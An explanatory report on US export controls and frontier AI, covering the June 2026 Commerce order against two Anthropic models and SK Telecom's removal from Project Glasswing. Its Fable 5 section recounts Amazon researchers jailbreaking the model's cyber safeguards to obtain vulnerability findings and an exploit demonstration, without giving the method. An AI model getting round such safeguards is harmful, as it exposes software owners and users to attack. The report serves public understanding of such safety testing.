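# US export controls on access to frontier AI models, and the problem of identifying China-linked companies

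## How US export controls work, and what they can control in AI

US export controls are federal rules that require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or shares them with foreigners. In artificial intelligence (AI), the government has applied these rules mostly to the specialized chips that train and run AI models, to try to keep the best chips out of China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the rules for the first time to restrict who may use particular AI models. A few days earlier, according to accounts based largely on anonymous officials, the White House had the AI company Anthropic cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean phone carrier, over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom denies the allegations. Both episodes raise the questions of what counts as an export when nothing is shipped and how to tell whether a company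 outside China has links to it.

### Who makes the rules

The authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the President regulate exports of technology and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons, and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department handles weapons, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions.

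Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to everything located in the United States, to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology. In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch incurred a penalty of about $36 million over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had produced and that it knew were going to the Chinese company Huawei. The items were subject to the EAR because the factories had used equipment derived from US technology, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The EAR do not cover published software and information.

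An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if a further rule requires one. That rule can apply because of the item, the recipient, or what the recipient will do.

### What triggers a license requirement

The Commerce Control List sets out controlled items under alphanumeric codes, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination, so the same chip may need a license for export to one country but not to another. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall under EAR99.

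The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that BIS reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides on additions and removals, and a listed party may write to the committee to ask for removal. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will judge applications, so the effect of a listing can range from extra paperwork to a near-total ban. BIS added 143 entities in 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's figures, and none in the first half of 2026.

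A buyer can get around a list of names by using a different name. Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said the customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the list, and that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a license, and its penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million. Listed parties can also own companies that are not on the list. BIS adopted a rule that would extend listings to those companies, but then suspended it.

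End-use and end-user controls fill some of the gaps. They depend on how an item will be used or who will use it, so they can apply even to ordinary items. One such rule covers military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. An office computer that a Chinese retailer could buy without a license may need one if the buyer is a military intelligence service. The seller therefore has to know something about its customers, which is easier for a factory-equipment maker with forty buyers than for a website with millions.

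### Export, reexport, transfer and deemed export

The EAR distinguish several ways an item can change hands. If a company in Texas ships a server full of controlled chips to Seoul, that is an export. Sending a controlled file there electronically is also an export, since the definition covers any "shipment or transmission" out of the United States. If the Korean buyer then sends the server on to Vietnam, that is a reexport, and US law still applies even though neither party is American. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Korea, that is an in-country transfer. This term also covers a change of end use within the same country, even if the server stays where it is.

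Even experienced companies can misjudge how reexport rules apply. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shifted some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List. Its compliance staff concluded that the finished machines counted as foreign-made. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the maximum the statute allowed and the second-largest penalty in BIS's history.

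Under the deemed export rule, sharing controlled information within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in Austin shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule covers "technology" (roughly, the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item) and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that a computer executes.

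These controls depend on the concept of a "release", which the EAR define as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it with a foreign person. Sharing a password can require the same authorization as sharing the technology itself, if the person sharing the password knows that a release will follow. Whether typing a question into an AI model and reading the answer involves any release is disputed.

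### "Is informed" letters

Most of the requirements above appear in public regulations, but BIS can also impose one privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. The letter comes from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or a designee. According to Miller & Chevalier, it cites an unacceptable risk of diversion (an item passing from an approved recipient to a forbidden one) or of other conduct against US interests. The letter binds only its recipient, and a competitor selling the same product may not know it exists.

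Before 2026, BIS used these letters fairly regularly, mostly for semiconductors and the equipment that makes them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the letters usually required a license for sales to specific counterparties in China, and a public restriction on the same parties often followed. The article ties the power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but the regulations are broader. The section that governs much of the Entity List allows BIS either to list an entity publicly or to inform an exporter that a license is required for that entity.

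BIS has also imposed license requirements that apply to a product and a country, whoever the buyer is. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip, which it had been selling in China, now needed a license. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the stated concern was that the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Nvidia said the government later told it that the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD learned that its MI308 chip was under the same restriction. These requirements changed which chip exports needed a license, but not what counted as an export, which both companies already understood.

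### Four things a government can control

A foreign company can get access to American AI in several ways. It can buy chips, rent time on someone else's chips, obtain a finished model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), or use a model whose weights stay on the provider's computers. In the last case, the company sends prompts and receives answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. These routes differ in what the foreign company ends up holding, and therefore in what a government can do if it later changes its mind.

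Chips are physical objects, so the US government cannot disable those already exported simply by revoking a license. It can refuse further sales and require a license before the buyer transfers the chips to someone else. The government has both tightened and loosened its policy on new sales. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, replacing a presumption of denial. Applicants must show, among other things, that the sales will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers.

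A customer that rents chips in a data center gets processing time and keeps only the results. The data center can end the contract quickly, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions this way. The rule requires a license for chips going into a data center when the exporter knows the facility will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

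Weights are the hardest of the four to recover. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, modify it and make more copies without the developer's knowledge. Commercial software often needs a license key that the vendor can decline to renew. The EAR treat such a key like the software it unlocks, so if BIS lists a customer after the sale, the next renewal may need an export license. A bare file of weights needs no key. The concern is limited to unpublished weights, because weights that a developer has published for anyone to download fall under the exclusion for published software.

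Model access leaves the provider with the most control, because the user receives only answers and the provider can close the account at once. The provider cannot retrieve answers it has already given. This hardly matters for most users, but a rival developer can collect many answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has frequently accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities this way. The rival keeps its distilled model after the account is closed, so ending access only partly helps a government worried about capabilities that have already leaked.

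Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that export law developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Chips and model weights fit that description, but rented computing and model access are continuing services. BIS responded to rented computing by controlling the chips that supply it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government has tried once to put AI models on the control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and certain model weights. According to Miller & Chevalier, close partners would be exempt from licensing, a middle group would get a presumption of approval, and China and others in the bottom tier would face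 a presumption of denial.

BIS created a new control-list entry, 4E091, for model weights. It covered the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, if their training used more than a set amount of computing. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over such weights when a foreign developer produced them abroad on controlled chips, including later fine-tuned versions (those trained further for a particular purpose). It warned data-center companies that helping certain foreign customers train such a model carried a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad without a license.

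Even the most ambitious AI export rule yet written, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, controlled model weights but let foreigners keep using the models. An archived copy, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes guidelines for foreign data centers that wanted a standing authorization to receive chips. Those guidelines say that providing API access to AI models is not prohibited, and would be only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States.

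The rule was never enforced. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced its rescission in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". The rule remained legally in place, though many accounts date its end to that day. BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a regulation to remove it, but a year later GAO found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to do so. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule, including entry 4E091, was formally removed only on November 19, 2026, by the same regulation that dealt with rented chips.

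In the summer of 2026, the control list had an unenforced entry for model weights and no entry for using a model. Officials therefore had no working list-based control for keeping a particular model away from foreign users.

### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

The models at issue that summer were Claude models, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new one, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, saying it was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. The company gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but that its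 practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Claude Mythos 5 is a later model in the same line. Claude Fable 5 is a model of the same class for the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Fable 5 went on sale on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone.

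## The allegations against SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Project Glasswing in early June 2026 and lost its access to Claude Mythos within about ten days. The carrier announced that it had joined, but almost everything known about its removal, including the reason, comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post and WIRED.

### Joining the program

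Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It had looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

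SK Telecom identified itself two days later, announcing that it had early access to Claude Mythos and planned to use it to defend its network, as Yoon's *SKT Joins Anthropic's 'Glasswing'* reported in the Korean outlet Edaily. It was still testing the model under its internal rules before using it on live services. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same corporate group as SK Telecom, reportedly got access too. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that South Korea's science ministry took part through the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

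The model was almost certainly Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic named in its June 2 announcement. Some later press accounts say it was Mythos 5, but that model came out a week after the expansion.

SK Telecom had already invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, when the two companies also agreed to develop an AI model for the telecommunications industry, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). SK Telecom's chief executive disclosed a further investment at a briefing in Tokyo on June 10, as Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration* reports.

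### The dispute over the partner list

The Washington Post published the officials' account on June 15. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* attributes it to two anonymous White House officials. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* gives this sequence of events. Anthropic sent the administration a list of 111 organizations that were to get Mythos, and the administration reviewed and approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also given access to about 50 others, and took several days to name them. During the delay, the administration began to consider export controls. When officials checked the additional names, they found a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China.

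Anthropic, however, wrote in its announcement that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with parties including the US government. Both accounts could be true if the government had cleared most of the new partners but not the last 50. That would roughly fit the numbers, since 111 and 50 add up to about 160, and Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations. This is only an inference, because neither side has published the lists.

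Both Asia Business Daily articles place the carrier among the 50 late additions, which would mean that the government had never approved it and that the officials' complaint was partly about procedure. Financial News (2026), summarizing the Post's report, places the carrier only on "the list submitted by Anthropic". The carrier could therefore instead have been among the original 111, which would mean that the government approved it and then changed its mind. The first version is more likely, because several accounts agree on it and it explains why the officials were annoyed.

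The timing is also unclear. The officials cited by the Post said that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks before it acted on June 12, but Anthropic announced the expansion only ten days before that. Either the government and the company were already arguing over names in May, or the administration was considering controls before the trouble with SK Telecom began, in which case the carrier may only have strengthened an existing concern.

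### The removal

WIRED reports that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access shortly after the expansion, and that Anthropic complied at once. Its source for the request is a person close to Anthropic. WIRED also reports that the government did not threaten export controls when it made the request. No exact date is public, but *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, from Tom's Hardware, places the removal days before the June 12 order.

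A source familiar with Anthropic gave the Post a similar account, saying that the company cut the carrier off as soon as the problem was discovered. *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹* (Seo, 2026), a Korean article on the news site iNews24, attributes this confirmation to Anthropic itself, so the company may have spoken to the Post. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

The evidence for the removal is therefore fairly good. People on Anthropic's side described it to two news organizations, and they had no obvious reason to invent an episode that embarrassed both their company and one of its investors. The evidence for the stated reason is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials who, in the accounts other outlets have published, gave no details about the alleged ties.

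Press accounts also disagree about how forceful the White House was. WIRED's article, as excerpted on Slashdot, says that the White House "asked", The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* says that it "told" Anthropic to cut off access, and Tom's Hardware says at one point that it "ordered" the change. The difference has legal consequences. An "is informed" letter from BIS would have bound Anthropic, and SK Telecom could have appealed an Entity List entry to a committee. None of these accounts mentions a letter, a listing or any other legal instrument directed at SK Telecom. If Anthropic acted on a request, it did so voluntarily, and SK Telecom had no formal decision to contest.

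WIRED's sources said that concerns about SK Telecom grew when Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the two matters together led the White House to lose trust in Anthropic. A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that the company saw them as separate issues, and that the letter imposing the June 12 order mentioned neither SK Telecom nor China.

Some retellings go further than WIRED. The Decoder's headline says that the alleged ties "triggered" the crisis, whereas WIRED wrote that the export controls "followed" the dispute over the carrier. Heise online's *Anthropic* says the officials suspect "covert" ties, a word not found in WIRED's article.

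### The carriers' denials

The Post did not name the Korean company, so on June 16 the Korean press asked the country's three large carriers whether they were the company involved. LG Uplus was the obvious one to ask because it uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its wired and wireless networks. It said it had never applied for access to Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such issues.

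Of the three, only SK Telecom was known to have joined Project Glasswing. In the English version of its statement that several outlets used, it said that nobody had confirmed the anonymous remarks and that "our company has no ties to China". Asia Business Daily adds that the carrier called itself unrelated to the incident, but in the words the newspaper quotes, the company disputes only the alleged links and does not address whether Anthropic had withdrawn access.

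WIRED then identified the company as SK Telecom, citing people familiar with the matter. The carrier did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment, so its denial addresses the Post's report about an unnamed company, not WIRED's later, more detailed article. The identification is still plausible. *백악관 지시 5분 만에 글로벌 셧다운* (Oh, 2026), an article for the Korean news agency Newsis, reports that SK Telecom was the only carrier from any country in Project Glasswing. If that is correct, the Post's description could hardly have fitted another company.

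### SK Telecom's own business in China

Most of the documented links to China are old, and the recent ones are small. Tom's Hardware has collected the most detailed figures and attributes some of them to company filings.

| Date | Link to China | Size | Document that Tom's Hardware cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | UNISK, a wireless joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom | Not given | None |
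| 2006 | Purchase of China Unicom convertible bonds, which later became shares | $1 billion, for a stake of about 6.6% | None |
| 2009 | Sale of the China Unicom stake | $1.3 billion | None |
| 2024 | Revenue in China | About $1.9 million | Annual report |
| 2024 | Employees in China | Seven | Annual report |
| 2025 | Remaining investment in UNISK | About $17 million | Filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission |

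The largest of these links was SK Telecom's stake in China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese carrier. SK Telecom was a significant shareholder for a few years. Owning such a stake gives the investor a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, which can be a source of pressure, but it does not give Beijing a vote in how the investor is run. SK Telecom sold the shares 17 years before it joined Project Glasswing.

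Oh doubts that the partnership with China Unicom could explain the White House's objection. The Newsis article describes the partnership as a matter from 20 years ago and says the shareholding and the joint venture both ended long ago. Other accounts agree about the shareholding, but Tom's Hardware found a $17 million investment in the joint venture, UNISK, in the 2025 filing. The filing is better evidence than the article of whether SK Telecom still held an interest, because the company has to answer to US regulators for what it reports there. However, an entry in a list of investments does not show how active the venture is or whether its staff have any contact with SK Telecom's network.

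SK Telecom's statement that it has "no ties to China" is therefore too broad if it means that the carrier does no business there. If it means that no Chinese company or government body has power over the carrier, the figures above don't contradict it.

Oh also argues that the allegation is hard to believe because SK Telecom is a strategic investor in Anthropic. This argument is weaker. The investment gave the carrier a stake in Anthropic's success and gave Anthropic years to get to know the carrier, but it does not rule out links that might worry a security official, such as a supplier, partner or employee with connections in China.

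### The rest of SK Group

SK Telecom belongs to SK Group, a conglomerate with extensive interests in China, including in semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware writes that the security concern is about this parent group rather than the carrier. WIRED also described the group's Chinese business, but as background and without attributing the point to any official. Other press reports pointed to the old partnership with China Unicom. Both explanations appear to be journalists' inferences about what the officials had in mind.

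The best-documented part of the group's Chinese business is SK hynix's memory chip plant in Wuxi. The US government knows this plant well because the plant depends on American manufacturing equipment. For years, SK hynix could import that equipment as a "validated end-user", a status that let approved factories in China receive controlled tools without a separate license for each shipment. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported that the Commerce Department removed SK hynix and Samsung from the list in 2025. At the end of that year, the government approved annual licenses that let both companies keep shipping tools to their Chinese factories in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses*, which relies on a Reuters report with unnamed sources.

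This history makes it harder to accept that officials objected to SK Group's overall exposure to China. SK hynix, the group's chipmaker, would have been a more natural target, because it runs a large factory in China, while SK Telecom has seven employees there. Yet SK hynix received Mythos in the same expansion, and none of the accounts of the Post's or WIRED's reporting mentions a request to end its access.

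Several explanations could reconcile the two decisions. Officials may worry more about a phone company than a chipmaker because a carrier handles the communications of millions of people, and a tool that finds software flaws could expose those communications. They may have unreleased intelligence about SK Telecom. They may also have raised SK hynix with Anthropic without anyone telling a reporter. Nothing published so far favors one explanation over the others.

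### Whether anything reached China

The officials reportedly objected to who had access to Mythos, not to anything SK Telecom had done with it. Nobody in either news report alleges that SK Telecom passed the model's answers to anyone in China, let it be used from there or broke the program's rules.

Such a transfer would matter because a list of the flaws in a carrier's software could help someone break into its network until the carrier fixed them. Other companies' software might also have some of the same flaws. A partner could also try to use the model to find flaws in somebody else's code. SK Telecom was still at the testing stage when it announced its access on June 4, and it lost that access within days, so it had little time to do either. There are no public figures on how much it used the model.

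A separate report claimed that the Chinese government had obtained Mythos. An article reproduced on the news page *China white house anthropic mythos* notes that the White House had not confirmed the claim. According to the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the US government had not brought up China in their discussions about export controls. This is one of the few statements from Anthropic on the subject that did not come from an anonymous source, and it is consistent with the June 12 letter, which reportedly did not mention China. It does not contradict WIRED's account of the request about SK Telecom, because that request came before those discussions.

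There is no sign that SK Telecom was on a US restricted-party list. The Entity List is public, and none of the press accounts reports that the company was on it or any other such list. A listing would have been the simplest way for officials to justify their objection.

### What happened to the carrier's access

Anthropic continued to treat SK Telecom as a partner in public. Tom's Hardware reported that on June 17, five days after the order against foreign nationals, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry that named the carrier among its local partners. *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, said at a press conference in Seoul that he was "very confident" the suspended models would return within days.

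American organizations got Mythos back first. In a letter dated June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Bloomberg, 2026). About 100 organizations, all in the United States, regained access at that stage, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

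The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, but this did not automatically restore foreign partners' access. Anthropic said the next day that Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organizations and that it would work with the government to extend access to other US and foreign partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). SK Telecom's return therefore still depended on talks between Anthropic and the administration that had objected to it.

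Nobody appears to have said publicly since then whether the carrier regained its access. Neither the US nor the South Korean government appears to have published any findings about the carrier's alleged ties to China.

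## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. Commerce imposed, narrowed and withdrew the requirement through three letters to the company, and never published it as a rule.

### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and both use the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it.

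Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for requests that could help a cyberattack. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. It said at the launch that it did not expect any model to withstand every "jailbreak" (a method of getting around a model's safeguards).

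A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

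An administration official gave a different impression in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both statements could be true if the official meant the phone calls of June 12, when Fable 5 was already on sale.

### The Amazon report

By June 11, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested.

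According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

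This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. The company said only that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", without specifying who raised the subject.

The next day, officials called Anthropic and demanded that it fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. In several calls, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He did not persuade the officials, and Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time.

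The letter took effect immediately. The earlier reporting places the 90-minute deadline before the letter, as part of the demand that Anthropic act voluntarily, but some later accounts say the letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

### The text of the June 12 letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which was an "is informed" letter like those BIS had earlier sent to chip companies. It was confidential, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16.

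Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement applied to any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

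The letter covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Under the EAR, the term generally means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organizations incorporated abroad. Anthropic would have needed a license to let a French citizen on a work visa in Boston use Fable 5, but not if that person had a green card. The license requirement also applied to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals.

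Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of ECRA that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other is the EAR's section on military-intelligence users, which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach them. It is disputed whether either provision covers the use of a model over the internet.

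Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person. The military-intelligence section covers a short list of countries, but Anthropic needed a license to serve users in Canada as well as in China.

The letter mentions China, but only in general terms. Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote of the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that the letter did not mention China, but Reuters had a copy, so its report is the better evidence. None of the published accounts of the letter reports that Lutnick accused any Chinese group of having used the models, or that he named SK Telecom.

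Lutnick also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and Anthropic said that he gave no specific details of the government's concern.

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need their sign-off, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said this letter had not gone through an interagency review.

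### The shutdown

Commerce had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. The order did not require a full shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. It said it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

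The models went offline during the evening. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote on his blog that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, and Fortune reports that both models were offline by 10 pm. Anthropic said it had recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models stayed available.

The reason Anthropic gave fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, whereas Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos 5. But Anthropic probably did not know the nationality of every employee using Mythos 5 at those organizations, and a single foreign engineer using it could have put Anthropic in breach.

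### Two accounts of the cause

Anthropic says the government overreacted to a minor flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. It also said it had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass.

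Anthropic later published a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

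The government's case was more about the model's abilities than the particular vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. Both sides could be right, since Amazon's researchers may have obtained only ordinary results while officials worried about what somebody else could obtain from the same model.

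That worry would be much stronger if a bypass reached the abilities unique to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found one that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report exposed none of those abilities, and nobody appears to have published evidence to the contrary.

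The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote on X on June 13 that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had called it not serious and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down. An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

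Other explanations rest only on anonymous sources. The Washington Post reported that the dispute over SK Telecom and the growing list of Glasswing partners had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. It also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got access.

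The order's scope gives some reason to doubt that SK Telecom or another Glasswing partner was the main cause. It covered only the two models released on June 9, not Claude Mythos Preview, the older model that SK Telecom had almost certainly used. If officials had mainly feared leaks through Glasswing partners, they would probably have included that model too. The Amazon report and the release of Fable 5 therefore look like the immediate cause. Lost trust may explain why officials gave Anthropic so little time.

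Kessler disputed the role of the Amazon report when he testified in July. The order "wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

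That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's views. The company says that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards, Commerce must have had another reason to consider the risk unacceptable. It could have judged, for example, that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities. Officials have not published an evaluation that would settle this.

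### The partial return on June 26

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by June 14 and met Commerce Department officials on June 15. According to press accounts, the officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The talks had stalled by June 16.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, later took a leading part in the negotiations. Amodei took what Wingrove and Metz call a "hands-off role", which people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction. Lutnick had addressed the June 12 letter to Amodei but sent the next two to Brown.

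In the letter of June 26, Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that he could change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included federal agencies as well as US companies.

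The exemption also made the order easier to comply with. Anthropic had needed to know the nationality of each person using a model under the first letter, but under the second it only had to know whether that person's employer was on the list.

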